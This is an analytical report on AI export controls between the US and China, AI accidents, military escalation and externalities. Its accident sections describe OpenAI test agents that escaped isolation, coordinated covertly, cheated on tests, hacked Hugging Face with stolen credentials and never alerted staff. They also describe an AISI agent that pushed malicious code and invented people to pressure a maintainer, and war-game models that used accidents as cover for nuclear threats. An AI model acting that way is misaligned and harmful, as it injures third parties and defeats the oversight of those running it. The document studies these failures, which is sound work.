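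The department closed most of this route with an interim final rule, which takes effect before the public can comment. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule. Stan's *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (2026) quotes a fellow of the Council on Foreign Relations who had never seen the bureau issue a rule that it had not written.

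The central requirement in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) is a licence for sending advanced chips to certain data centres, anywhere in the world. A company needs the licence if it knows that the data centre will supply "significant" computing to companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, which includes China. Officials decide on applications case by case. The requirement has an exception for recommender systems, such as the software that picks videos for a social media feed.

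"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, or TPP. A chip's TPP is the number of trillions of operations it can do in a second multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it works on. The H200 does almost 2,000 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800 and the threshold equals about 760 H200s. That is a small cluster by the standards of frontier AI. If each chip did 400 trillion useful operations a second, 760 of them would need about ten years to perform 10<sup>26</sup> operations, the amount that China uses in its own draft to identify very large models. The rule therefore covers many rentals that are far too small to train a frontier model but large enough to run one for a lot of users.

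The rule also requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the data centre's customers are. The department considers these countries more likely than most to let chips reach China. Companies with an American headquarters or ultimate parent are exempt if the exporter reports the shipments.

New rules also require chip factories to presume that an advanced chip is for data centres, and therefore subject to export controls, unless its designer can show otherwise. Designers in countries to which exports need a licence, such as China, have fewer ways to do so, which makes it harder for a Chinese company to design its own AI chip and have a foreign factory make it.

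Finally, the rule formally repeals most of Biden's rule of January 2025, including the control on model weights that the government had never enforced.

Almost all of this took effect on 19 November 2026, when the government published the rule. Data centres that were already supplying significant computing to Chinese-owned companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) describes the 90 days as a deadline for companies with pending or ongoing chip sales, but the rule gives that time to the data centres. Qualifying shipments that were already in transit have a separate 30-day allowance. The public can comment until 19 January 2027, and the department may change the rule afterwards.

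### A data centre in Malaysia

Suppose a Malaysian company has 2,000 H200s in a data centre and rents 1,000 of them to a company in Singapore whose ultimate parent is in Beijing. The rented chips total 15.8 million TPP, which is over the threshold. Before the rule, the Singaporean company would have needed a licence to buy the chips but not to rent them.

If the rental began before 19 November, the data centre has until 17 February to get a licence, and if it continues without one it will "face future export restrictions". If it signs the contract in December, it needs a licence before it gives the new customer access. The rule covers later changes of use, so it applies even if the company bought the chips legally, or bought them second-hand. It also applies despite the customer's Singaporean address, because the customer's ultimate parent is Chinese.

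The two companies might try to split the work between two buildings with 500 chips each, or 7.9 million TPP per building. But according to Morrison Foerster, data centres count as one if a network lets them share resources and work as a whole. Two unconnected centres would each fall below the threshold, so a customer with several small jobs could still divide them between such centres.

The customer might instead say it will use the chips only to recommend products to online shoppers, in which case nobody needs a licence. But the same chips could train a language model overnight, and the data centre would have to detect this. It would also have to find out who ultimately owns each customer. Morales (2026), in *Nvidia warns customers of new US rule*, reports that Nvidia has warned its customers that the rule could expose them to lawsuits for serving Chinese clients. Some data centres may turn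 away Chinese business altogether.

If the Malaysian company wants another 1,000 chips, its supplier needs a licence, even if all the company's customers are Malaysian. An American cloud company nearby can get the same chips without one, though it too needs permission to rent a significant number of them to a Chinese-owned company. The rule therefore gives American cloud companies an advantage over local ones.

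### China's draft catalogue

On 16 October 2026 China's commerce and science ministries published notice No. 48, a draft revision of their catalogue of technologies that companies may not export or may export only with a licence. The draft adds 40 technologies, of which 23 concern AI and the rest biomedicine and solar power (商务部, 2026). Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* reports that the ministries would prohibit exports of 14 of these and restrict exports of the other 26.

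A Chinese journalist, 荣 (2026), in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, sets out the limits in the draft's annex. Companies could not export a large model trained on what Chinese law calls core data, or a high-performance agent built mainly for defence, critical infrastructure or core government work. They would need a licence to export the core technology of a large model that meets any one of these conditions:

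- its training took at least 10<sup>26</sup> operations;
- it has at least 2 trillion weights;
- it ranks among the ten most capable in the world.

They would also need one for an agent that can plan a task of at least 20 steps and succeeds at 90 per cent or more of the steps. This is not a very high standard. If every step has to succeed and failures are independent, an agent that just meets it would finish a 20-step task only about one time in eight.

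Foreigners could still use the models through a website, an app or a programming interface (which lets other software send requests to a model). The ministry treats something as an export only if restricted technology moves from China to another country, and with this kind of access the weights stay on the company's servers. A company does need a licence to install a restricted model on a foreign customer's machines. It also needs one to install the model on its own cloud abroad, but can get that licence automatically.

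China's approach is almost the reverse of the American one. The United States restricts remote use of chips because computing is what a rival wants from them. China exempts remote use of models from its controls because it brings in revenue and keeps the weights in the country, although a rival with enough access can still distil the model.

The draft imposes few requirements on companies that publish large models openly. The controls do not cover anything already in the public domain through an open release or an academic paper. For future releases, the ministry promises automatic licences and says in 央视新闻's *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026) that companies will basically be able to export as soon as they have filed the paperwork. Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max both have more than 2 trillion weights, according to 荣, but their open versions are exempt. Baidu's ERNIE 5.0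 is also over the limit but is not exempt, because Baidu has not published the weights.

Notice No. 48 left the catalogue open for comment until 15 November. From the day of publication, it also required companies to register exports of the listed technologies until a final version takes effect. Companies must register before they transfer ownership, license the technology for use abroad, or let a foreign owner take control of it. They have to name the recipient, the country and the expected price, which is awkward for an open release that anyone can download free of charge. DeepSeek and MiniMax nevertheless completed the process for open release and overseas licensing within a week, according to ChinaTechNews' *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026). So for now the government mainly gets advance notice of what its companies will publish, but officials could later delay the licences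 that they now grant automatically.

The requirement about foreign owners seems to come from the case of Manus, a popular AI agent. The company behind it moved its headquarters and key staff from China to Singapore in the summer of 2025, and in December the American company Meta agreed to buy the company for more than $2 billion. Chinese officials began an investigation within two weeks and blocked the sale in April 2026. Under the new system, they would hear about such a deal before it went through.

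Chinese officials say the revision is routine and targets no country. They also say it is meant to keep systems that write malicious software out of the wrong hands. *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (Global Times, 2026) quotes a more openly defensive view from Cui Fan, a professor of trade, who wants to stop countries that restrict China's research from "cherry-picking" its best technology. The draft serves all these motives, but its generous treatment of open models suggests that Beijing still cares more about spreading its AI than about withholding it.

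### Rare earths

China's most powerful means of denying supplies to other countries is its control of rare earths, a group of metals that manufacturers need for strong magnets and some chipmaking equipment. It refines about 90 per cent of the world's supply. In April 2025, during a trade war with the United States, China began to require export licences for seven of these metals. Supplies fell so quickly that Ford had to stop production at a Chicago factory for a week.

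In October 2025 China went further and claimed authority over some foreign goods in which Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1 per cent of the value. It said it would review licence applications connected with advanced chips case by case. The United States had long claimed similar authority over foreign products made with American technology. After Trump and Xi met at the end of that month, the United States suspended its rule on the affiliates of blacklisted companies for a year, and China suspended its October controls for the same period but kept those from April.

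Rare earths are well suited to a strategy of denial because new refineries take years to build. But controls on them weaken as the target country develops its own supply. The US government has started to pay for mines and magnet factories, including by buying a stake in the mining company MP Materials, much as Beijing pays for Chinese chip factories.

### Has denial worked?

Nobody knows how many chips smugglers have taken to China, but one case suggests the number could be large. Megaspeed, a Singaporean company, supplies computing to Chinese companies from data centres in Southeast Asia, and US investigators suspect it diverted Nvidia chips to China. Johnson cites reports of $12 billion in deals between Megaspeed and Nvidia. If each chip cost $40,000, including its share of the server, that would pay for 300,000 chips, though only some may have reached China.

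Enforcement has been slow. According to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026), the Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024, Nvidia stopped selling to it in June 2025, and the criminal case was still open in November 2026. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Commerce had been late to restrict sales to the company. Even if Megaspeed smuggled no chips, its Chinese customers could still legally rent the use of them.

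There is less evidence about Chinese substitutes. Meituan's training run showed that a large model can be trained on Chinese chips, but not how many such chips China can make, or at what cost. Chinese factories cannot buy ASML's extreme-ultraviolet machines, so they need more steps to make an advanced chip and have to discard more of the chips they make. The equipment controls may therefore have done more lasting damage than the chip controls. Some US senators want to compel the Netherlands and Japan to match American restrictions on equipment, which suggests that they see gaps in the equipment controls too.

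American models are only about three months ahead of Chinese ones. Chang (2026), in *Zhipu, DeepSeek push China’s trillion-parameter AI frontier amid US clampdown*, describes Chinese developers building ever larger models despite the restrictions. The small gap does not show that the controls have failed, because no one can observe how large it would have been without them. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) concludes that the controls have helped keep Anthropic and OpenAI ahead, while Chinese companies find ways to get around the restrictions. That seems right, although it would be hard to prove.

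A country needs chips to run its models as well as to train them, so comparing the best models also misses part of what the controls do. Denying China chips probably limits the amount of AI it can use more than the quality of its best model. The controls have less effect on the spread of Chinese models abroad, because anyone with chips can download the weights and run them.

The controls have probably slowed China down and raised its costs without keeping it far from the frontier. Whether that is a success depends on how soon AI will matter most. If AI becomes vastly more powerful in the next few years, a chip shortage in those years could be decisive even if China later overcomes it. If its benefits arrive over decades, as electricity's did, the United States will have delayed China by a few years but also pushed it to build a chip industry that no longer needs American suppliers.

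### What denial does to trust

Rivals that want to prevent AI disasters have to share some information and believe some promises. Critics of the controls say that denying a rival technology erodes the trust this requires. If a government thinks its rival wants to hold it back permanently, it will see a proposal for joint safety rules as another attempt to do that. China's commerce ministry warned of countermeasures within a day of the November rule, according to EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026).

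American officials also worry that restrictions could harm relations with China. Trump suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick may have held back restrictions on Megaspeed to avoid a "blow up" with China, and said he understood both sides of the argument.

Yet four years of controls have not stopped the two countries from talking. In September 2026 they set up a dialogue on advanced AI and a channel for reporting incidents, and they had already agreed to keep people in charge of decisions about nuclear weapons. These agreements require little trust, because each side wants them whatever the other does. An agreement to limit training or admit inspectors would require far more, and the critics may well be right about agreements of that kind.

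The truce of 2025 also showed that controls have some value in negotiations, because states can trade them away. But if both governments expect to bargain with controls, each has a reason to add new ones before every summit. Companies and the rival government then cannot tell which controls are meant for security and which are meant to be traded away.

### Does a lead buy time for safety?

Supporters of denial can reply, as Aschenbrenner does, that a comfortable lead gives a state time to make its AI safe. On this view, chip controls are better than racing faster because they widen the lead without speeding anyone up.

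Suppose that a Chinese developer needs 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train a model that matches the American leader's. With 20,000 chips that each do 400 trillion useful operations a second, training takes about 145 days. With 10,000 chips it takes 290 days, so halving the supply gives the leader almost five extra months. But if the developer learns a technique that halves the number of operations it needs, 10,000 chips can finish the training in 145 days. Knowledge that leaks from the leader helps the developer learn such techniques, so chip controls would cause a longer delay if American companies also guarded their methods and model weights better.

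The extra months improve safety only if someone uses them for safety work. The November rule puts duties on exporters, data centres and chip factories, but it leaves American AI developers free to use the time to build a more powerful model instead. They also compete with each other, and a company a year ahead of every Chinese rival may be only weeks ahead of the next American one.

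## Accidents, civilian and military

A lead in AI does not protect a state from its own systems. In July 2026 OpenAI and a British government institute each discovered that agents they were testing had attacked strangers over the internet without being told to.

### What counts as an accident

An accident is unintended harm caused by a system. Misuse is the deliberate use of a working system to do harm, as when a criminal has a model write malicious software. Sabotage is deliberately making another party's system fail. An emergent effect is unintended harm from the interaction of systems that each work as designed. It is harder to prevent than an ordinary accident because engineers who test any one of the systems will find nothing wrong with it.

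In 2018 a self-driving car in Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed a pedestrian who was pushing a bicycle across the road. Macrae (2021) describes this crash and several fatal crashes involving Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system. These were clearly accidents, since nobody wanted the cars to crash.

The failure of Microsoft's chatbot Tay is harder to classify. Soon after Microsoft released it in 2016, users taught it to post racist abuse. This was sabotage because the users meant to do it, but they succeeded only because Microsoft had overlooked a weakness. Saboteurs often depend on such oversights, so some of the work that prevents accidents also prevents sabotage.

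Suppose two countries each have a program that guards a network. If anyone probes the network, the program probes back to find out who it is. Both programs do well in tests. When they interact, each treats the other's probe as an attack and responds with more probes, until both networks are too busy to function. Neither country could have found this emergent effect by testing its own program.

The break-in at Hugging Face was an accident that looked like an attack. The company announced on 16 July 2026 that intruders had got into its systems, and for the next four days it could not know that they were OpenAI's test agents. The agents had picked Hugging Face as a target, used other people's passwords and coordinated their work. It was an accident because no person at OpenAI intended it, but a victim cannot observe intent. If the victim had been a power company during a crisis over Taiwan,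 its government might have had to decide how to respond before it knew whether the break-in was deliberate. A government that had ordered an attack could also claim afterwards that it was an accident.

This definition counts only people's intentions, because a government deciding whether to retaliate needs to know what the people on the other side wanted. One could argue that some of the agents intended the attack, since they wrote in their reasoning that it was outside their task and then carried on.

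### Danzig's argument

Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, argued in *Technology Roulette* (2018) that pursuing military superiority makes accidents more likely. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, published the report. Danzig accepts that the United States has good reasons to want better technology than its adversaries, but he says that superiority is not the same as security.

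Danzig begins by claiming that complex, opaque, new and interconnected technologies will fail, and that armed forces will at times lose control of them. (He means any loss of control, not only the lasting kind that AI researchers usually have in mind.) Some of his evidence comes from nuclear weapons. Breaking Defense's *Why A 'Human In The Loop' Can't Control AI* (2018), an article based on an interview with him, describes how the US Air Force accidentally dropped two nuclear bombs on North Carolina, though neither detonated. A test at Bikini Atoll was far more powerful than its designers had predicted, and its fallout contaminated over 600 people. Military AI has the further problem that nobody can test it properly in peacetime. A self-driving car can practise on real roads, but a military system will face an enemy who tries to do something it has never encountered.

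Deterrence does not prevent accidents. A threat of retaliation works by persuading an enemy not to attack, but a software fault happens without anyone deciding to cause it. A bigger arsenal may therefore reduce the number of attacks without changing the number of accidents.

Danzig argues that technological superiority increases the risk of accidents, because rivals soon copy new technology. Many of them will have lower safety standards and less money for safety. Their accidents can also spread across borders, as a pathogen or computer virus does. As the number of systems grows, so do the ways they can interact, since ten systems can form 45 pairs and a hundred can form 4,950. So when the United States invents a dangerous technology, it raises the chance that someone else's accident with it will harm Americans.

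The point about deterrence seems right, with one small exception. The threat of retaliation might prevent some accidents indirectly, because a state that expects punishment for an accident has a reason to be more careful. The point about copying is well supported for AI, because open-weight models closely follow the best closed ones. The evidence that the copies will go to less careful people is weaker. The failures of July 2026 happened at a leading American company and at an institute that exists to test AI for safety. These organisations had the most capable models, so they met new kinds of failure first. Less careful developers may do worse when they have similar models, but frontier development is already dangerous.

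Even if every step of this argument is correct, it does not follow that the United States should give up superiority, because superiority might prevent a war worse than all the accidents. Danzig thinks nobody can estimate the risk of accidents reliably, so nobody can compare the two dangers with much confidence. His recommendations are therefore modest. He wants the armed forces to plan for accidents as seriously as they plan for attacks, and to design systems that are easy to recover when they fail. He also wants the United States to help its opponents control their own technology, through shared reporting systems and contingency plans. IARPA, the US intelligence agencies' research funder, already had a checklist with a similar purpose. Before starting a programme, its managers had to ask how soon a rival could turn the technology into a weapon, whether they would regret developing it if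 it leaked, and how foreign spies might misinterpret the work.

### Are accidents inevitable?

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in the 1980s that in some systems accidents are "normal", meaning that they will happen sooner or later however hard people try to prevent them. *Machine Failing* (2024), an article about military software, explains that such systems are complex, so their parts interact in ways that operators cannot follow, and tightly coupled, so one failure quickly causes the next. No organisation can fully combine the central control that tight coupling requires with the local control that complexity requires. Control needs to be central because a small mishap can spread before anyone has time to discuss it, and local because only the people on the spot understand what is going wrong.

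A false alarm in 1979 illustrates Perrow's point. Data from a training tape got into the US missile-warning computers just as a circuit in a ground station briefly failed. The computers reported a major Soviet nuclear attack, and the United States began preparing to retaliate. Either fault alone would have been manageable, but hardly anyone would have thought to plan for both at once.

Other researchers reply that some organisations, which they call high-reliability organisations, run dangerous systems for decades with very few accidents. They most often cite the US Navy's nuclear submarines and aircraft carriers. These organisations study their failures carefully and defer to whoever knows most about a problem, regardless of rank. They can centralise authority or spread it out as needed, and they let experienced operators bypass procedures that do not fit the situation.

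The two views conflict less than they seem to. A system with a 1 per cent chance of disaster each year has a 63 per cent chance of at least one in a century. If good management cuts the yearly chance to 0.1 per cent, the chance over a century falls to about 10 per cent. Perrow could still say that disaster is inevitable over a long enough period, but most people would consider the reduction worthwhile.

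*Machine Failing* argues that both sides focus on too late a stage, because designers make most of the decisions that matter for safety before anyone uses the system. In 1991 an American Patriot missile battery failed to intercept an Iraqi missile that killed 28 US soldiers in Saudi Arabia. The battery's software lost precision when it ran for a long time without a restart. Engineers knew about the fault and had written a fix, but they did not treat it as urgent because they assumed that no unit would leave the computer on for so long. The failure happened because the soldiers and the engineers had not talked to each other enough. It was not a normal accident in Perrow's sense, since people understood the cause, and the unit could not have prevented it by being better organised.

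AI developers usually do better on this point, because they revise their systems constantly and watch how people use them. But this also means they discover many faults only after release, which is dangerous when the system is a weapon. The Nautilus Institute's *An Engineering Perspective on Avoiding Inadvertent Nuclear War* suggests removing unnecessary complexity from the most important nuclear systems, though it expresses doubt that the Pentagon is willing to do this. It also attributes many well-known disasters as much to bad management as to bad technology.

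### The Hugging Face incident

For the hacking test that led to the break-in, OpenAI ran its models as agents with some safeguards off. Each agent was supposed to work alone, in an environment with no internet access. The company had several warnings before anything happened to Hugging Face. The dates below come from OpenAI's August 2026 technical report.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who knew |
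| --- | --- | --- |
| Late May | Agents leave notes for each other on an internal server and get onto the internet | One team at OpenAI |
| 27 June | An alert leads staff to the hacking test | On-call staff, who advise that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | Staff find that agents have taken over the server | Security staff, who fix it but miss the importance of the notes |
| 7 July | Hacking tests resume | |
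| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | Nobody at OpenAI |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the break-in | The public, but not the source |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the break-in | OpenAI, which tells Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces its involvement | The public |

Hugging Face was the most affected. The agents ran their own code on 41 of its servers, copied four private collections of source code and obtained passwords and other credentials for other parts of its business. They also used accounts and software belonging to customers of two other companies as staging posts. OpenAI says its own customers' data were not affected.

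Hugging Face had already discovered the break-in itself, and therefore learned its source nine days after it began. OpenAI had contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but as a customer asking whether its own data were safe.

OpenAI invited two researchers from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and one from the safety group Redwood Research to examine the agents' behaviour. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report that they spent a total of six days on OpenAI's premises and found that about 1,200 agents had used the shared notes. Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) adds, from the same investigation, that the agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them attacked Hugging Face directly. According to Axios'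 *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026), only a handful considered alerting OpenAI's staff, and none did.

The agents gained nothing from the break-in. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that they were looking for solutions to their test problems. Of the 898 problems, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and 93 per cent of the problems the agents discussed were among these. Most of the agents had already got the right answer by cheating, but they had read a public description of the test and concluded that the answer alone would not count, although in OpenAI's version it did. The company also found that one of its training runs had rewarded increasingly elaborate cheating, which may have made the main model more likely to behave this way.

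Perrow's theory explains part of this. Hardly anyone would have predicted that agents in separate tests would cooperate through a server meant for distributing software. But the system was not tightly coupled, since OpenAI had about six weeks between the first sign of trouble and the start of the July attack. A high-reliability organisation would probably have told its security staff what the team saw in May, and they might then have kept the tests closed in July. OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have led to a quicker response. *AI Accidents*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, points out that nearly every disaster looks predictable afterwards, which is a reason to be a little forgiving. Still, staff had traced the alert in June to the right test.

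The evidence about these missed warnings comes almost entirely from OpenAI. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that the company asked the outside researchers to examine only 7 to 13 July. That period covers most of the attack, but not the weeks when someone could have prevented it or the week when OpenAI failed to notice it. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR has since called for independent investigations into the root causes of such incidents. METR wants investigators to check, among other things, whether the developer's planned fixes would work.

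### The British test incident

The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests frontier models. In late July 2026 it was testing agents on a hacking problem in a simulated network. Unlike OpenAI, it had deliberately connected the agents to the internet so they could download tools. It had also switched off the filters that normally stop a model from helping with cyberattacks.

AISI's *Incident Report* counts 122 attempts at the problem by seven models. In ten of them, an agent went beyond its task and acted against real people or organisations, 19 times in all. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in nine of its 43 attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35. Most of the trouble came from one long series of actions by a single agent. It tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented several people to pressure the volunteer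 who had to approve it, but the volunteer refused.

AISI found no evidence that anyone came to harm. The unauthorised actions began on 25 July, but AISI did not notice them until 28 July, when an alert showed data leaving one of its machines. It then shut everything down within an hour. Before publishing its account, AISI told GitHub, which hosted the project, and contacted the other people affected. The account does not give dates for these warnings.

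AISI handled its incident better than OpenAI did, because it caught the problem itself before any victim had to announce it. But its agents had been much less successful, and AISI admits that in several cases they failed only narrowly. It had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models and did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved.

The model may have mistaken the people for part of the test. AISI's first report found mixed evidence on this. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, a follow-up that AISI published in October, replayed the situation. Telling the model that its target was a real person unconnected to the test did not make it attack less often. When AISI asked it separately, the model often answered that such an attack would be harmful. A model can therefore give the right answer about a rule in conversation and break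 the rule while it works, which makes it hard to judge a model by questioning it.

### False alarms and friendly fire

Hugging Face called the police, but a state that thinks a rival has attacked it may hit back, and an accident can then escalate into a war that neither side wanted. Rendall and colleagues worry that automation will leave leaders less time to find out what has happened. A weak state that fears losing its nuclear weapons in a first strike might let a machine decide when to launch them. The Soviet Union built a system close to this, known as the "dead hand".

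Danzig points to 1914 as an earlier case of leaders running out of time. Germany's plan to mobilise its army by railway was too intricate to change quickly. When the Kaiser asked whether he could fight Russia without also fighting France, his generals told him that the attempt would throw the army into chaos. AI might make such plans easier to change, but it might also produce plans that no general understands.

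The most famous false alarm came on 26 September 1983, when Soviet satellites indicated that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, had to tell his superiors whether the attack was real. He reported a false alarm because he thought the Americans would not start a nuclear war with only five missiles, and because ground radar had not confirmed the launch. The satellites had apparently mistaken sunlight on high clouds for missiles.

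Petrov's reasoning can be put in numbers. Suppose that the chance of a real attack on a given night is 1 in 100,000. Suppose also that a warning system detects 99 per cent of real attacks and gives a false alarm on one peaceful night in 1,000. If the alarm sounds, the chance that the attack is real is

(0.00001 × 0.99) ÷ (0.00001 × 0.99 + 0.99999 × 0.001),

or about 1 per cent. The system seems very accurate, yet 99 of its 100 alarms are false, simply because real attacks are so rare. But if a crisis has raised the chance of an attack to 1 in 1,000, the same alarm means a real attack about half the time. False alarms are therefore most dangerous when the two sides already expect the worst, and this is also when they have most reason to put their forces on automatic.

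Automated air defences have already killed people by mistake. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, a Patriot battery's computer misidentified a British jet as an enemy, and the battery's missile killed both crew members. According to Breaking Defense, the soldier in charge did not override the firing decision in time. The US Army ordered its batteries off automatic mode, but one unit misunderstood an order and switched it back on, which led to the death of a US Navy pilot. Britain and the United States were allies and had every reason to believe that these deaths were accidental. But when an American warship, the *Vincennes*, shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people on board in 1988, Iran never accepted that it was a mistake.

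### Language models in simulated crises

Armed forces are exploring whether language models could help analyse a crisis, so researchers have begun to test how models act when put in charge of imaginary countries. In 2024, Rivera and colleagues found that several models tended to escalate. The same year, Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in an imaginary crisis between the United States and China, and found that the models were more aggressive. Those experiments used older models and mostly simple tasks.

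In a larger experiment, described in *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash lead two fictional nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union. They played 21 games, including one for each model against a copy of itself. In each turn, both models assessed the situation and predicted what the other would do. Each then announced an intention and chose an action, which did not have to match the intention. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. The side that chose the more aggressive action generally gained territory, and a large enough gain won the game.

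Payne also included accidents. Whenever a model chose an action at the nuclear level, including threats, the software had a 5 to 15 per cent chance of replacing it with an action one to three steps more severe. The model learned that this was an accident, but its opponent did not.

At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, the smaller kind meant for a battlefield, in 95 per cent of the games. Both sides made nuclear threats or similar signals in 95 per cent of the games too. Press coverage gave the first figure a lot of attention, although King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) uses 95 per cent for nuclear threats. Three games reached all-out nuclear war. Eight of the possible actions were concessions, and no model ever chose one, even when it was losing. After one side took an action at the nuclear level, the other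 de-escalated only a quarter of the time.

GPT-5.2 played cautiously in games without a deadline and lost all four against the other models. In games with a deadline, it won six out of eight, often by using or threatening nuclear weapons shortly before time ran out.

These results are less alarming than they look. *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, points out that the accidents could only make an action more aggressive. They happened 46 times in the 21 games and caused two of the three all-out nuclear wars. In both cases GPT-5.2 had chosen something less extreme, though in one it was already a nuclear campaign. The game then ended immediately, so the experiment cannot show whether the two sides would have recovered from the accident. The rules also rewarded aggression, and a model trying to win such a game may not give the same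 advice to a real president.

Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, object more generally that war games normally serve to study how people make decisions under pressure, and a game between models provides very little evidence of what human leaders would do. They are not surprised that the models escalated, because the models learned from published writing on nuclear strategy, which is mostly about threats and resolve and much less about how to back down or accept defeat. Governments also publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons to deter adversaries.

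So the 95 per cent figure is not an estimate of anything in the real world. The change in GPT-5.2's behaviour is more useful, because it suggests that a model that seems restrained in one test may not be restrained in another. Even this finding is tentative, because Payne had only a few games of each kind, and the games with deadlines also had different plots, which may explain some of the change.

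After one accidental escalation, Claude wrote that the mistake might give it cover for a deliberate nuclear threat, because its opponent would see both as part of a plan. Another model, Gemini, decided to use the reputation for recklessness that an accident had given it. A human government could likewise be tempted to keep quiet about an accident because it had frightened a rival. An incident channel like the one Washington and Beijing agreed on in September works only if both governments resist that temptation.

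### Does a human in the loop help?

The usual answer to all these dangers is to keep a "human in the loop", a person who must approve what a system does or can stop it. Danzig thinks this is "of little and declining benefit", mainly because the person usually depends on the machine for information. The commander of a missile battery, for example, sees an aircraft only as a symbol on a screen. If the computer has labelled a friendly jet as an enemy, the commander has nothing to check the label against.

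The person may also lack time or training. An Air France airliner crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after a minor sensor fault caused the autopilot to disconnect. The junior pilot, who suddenly had full control, pulled the nose up until the plane stalled, and all 228 people on board died. The normal computerised safety limits would have prevented this if they had been in place. The plane would have been safer with less human control at that moment, so adding a person does not always reduce the risk. CNAS's *Autonomous weapons operational risk* (2021) sensibly compares the risks of autonomous weapons with those of weapons that keep a person in the loop.

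Elish (2019) studied accidents with automated systems and found that responsibility tends to shift from the machine to the nearest operator, who often knows little about how it works. A person who cannot really control a system may therefore be useful to its makers as someone to blame, and the makers then have less reason to fix the system.

Petrov, however, was a human in the loop, and he may have prevented a nuclear war. The volunteer who rejected the malicious code in July 2026 stopped something that AISI's technical safeguards had not. Danzig's claim is therefore too sweeping, and it helps to look at what these two people had that the Patriot crew did not.

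Petrov and the volunteer both had some information that did not come from the system they were judging. Petrov knew roughly what an American first strike ought to look like, and the volunteer could read the code. Both also had time to think, although Petrov had only minutes. In both cases nothing would happen unless someone took a further step, so the volunteer could stop the code by doing nothing. The Patriot crew had only seconds to stop the battery from firing, and it would fire if they did nothing.

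These conditions explain some failures better than whether a person was involved. OpenAI had people in the loop on 27 June, and they had plenty of time, but they let the test continue because they did not understand what they were seeing. A promise to keep people involved in military decisions, like the one Trump and Xi have discussed, offers little protection unless those people also have independent information and time to use it.

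Danzig is probably right that the benefit is declining. OpenAI's agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in about a week. Reading one every ten seconds, for eight hours a day, would take more than three weeks. People will have to rely on other software to choose what they see, and OpenAI is now spending more on AI that monitors its agents' reasoning. The agents' supervisors will then depend on a machine for their information, much as the Patriot crew did.

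The volunteer was also not part of any oversight process that AISI had designed. He or she maintained a piece of free software, had never agreed to take part in a British government test, and happened to be careful.

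## Costs that fall on other states

The volunteer who rejected AISI's malicious code protected everyone who used the software, and nobody paid for that protection. If the code had got through, most of the harm would have fallen on people with no connection to the test. A government deciding whether to allow a test or a release has good reason to consider harm to its own citizens, but much less reason to consider harm abroad.

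### What counts as an externality

An externality is an unpriced effect of one party's activity on another's welfare. A factory that pollutes a river, for instance, pays for its coal and workers but not for the fish it kills. *On the definition of externality as a missing market* (Berta, 2017) traces this definition to the economist Kenneth Arrow, who thought of an externality as a missing market. If fishermen could sell the right to pollute the river, the factory would have to buy it from them.

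Economists usually leave out losses that come only through prices. If a new bakery sells cheaper bread, the old bakery loses money but customers save money. The dead fish are different because nobody gains from the fishermen's loss.

Some economists also exclude deliberate harm from their definition of an externality. Berta repeats an example from William Baumol and Wallace Oates, in which a driver swerves to splash mud on a pedestrian he dislikes. Baumol and Oates do not call this an externality, because the harm was the purpose of the act. Deliberate harm is also harder to remedy by agreement. A driver who splashes people because he is in a hurry loses little by slowing down, so he and the pedestrians can easily find an arrangement that suits everyone, whereas a driver who wants to splash them would have to give up his aim.

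A pathogen that escapes from a laboratory and a faulty AI agent that damages foreign networks are both externalities in the strict sense, because they do real damage that nobody intended. Emissions from the power stations that supply data centres also qualify, since carbon dioxide warms every country wherever it comes from. But if the same data centres raise electricity prices in a neighbouring country, the higher bills there do not qualify, because the loss comes through prices.

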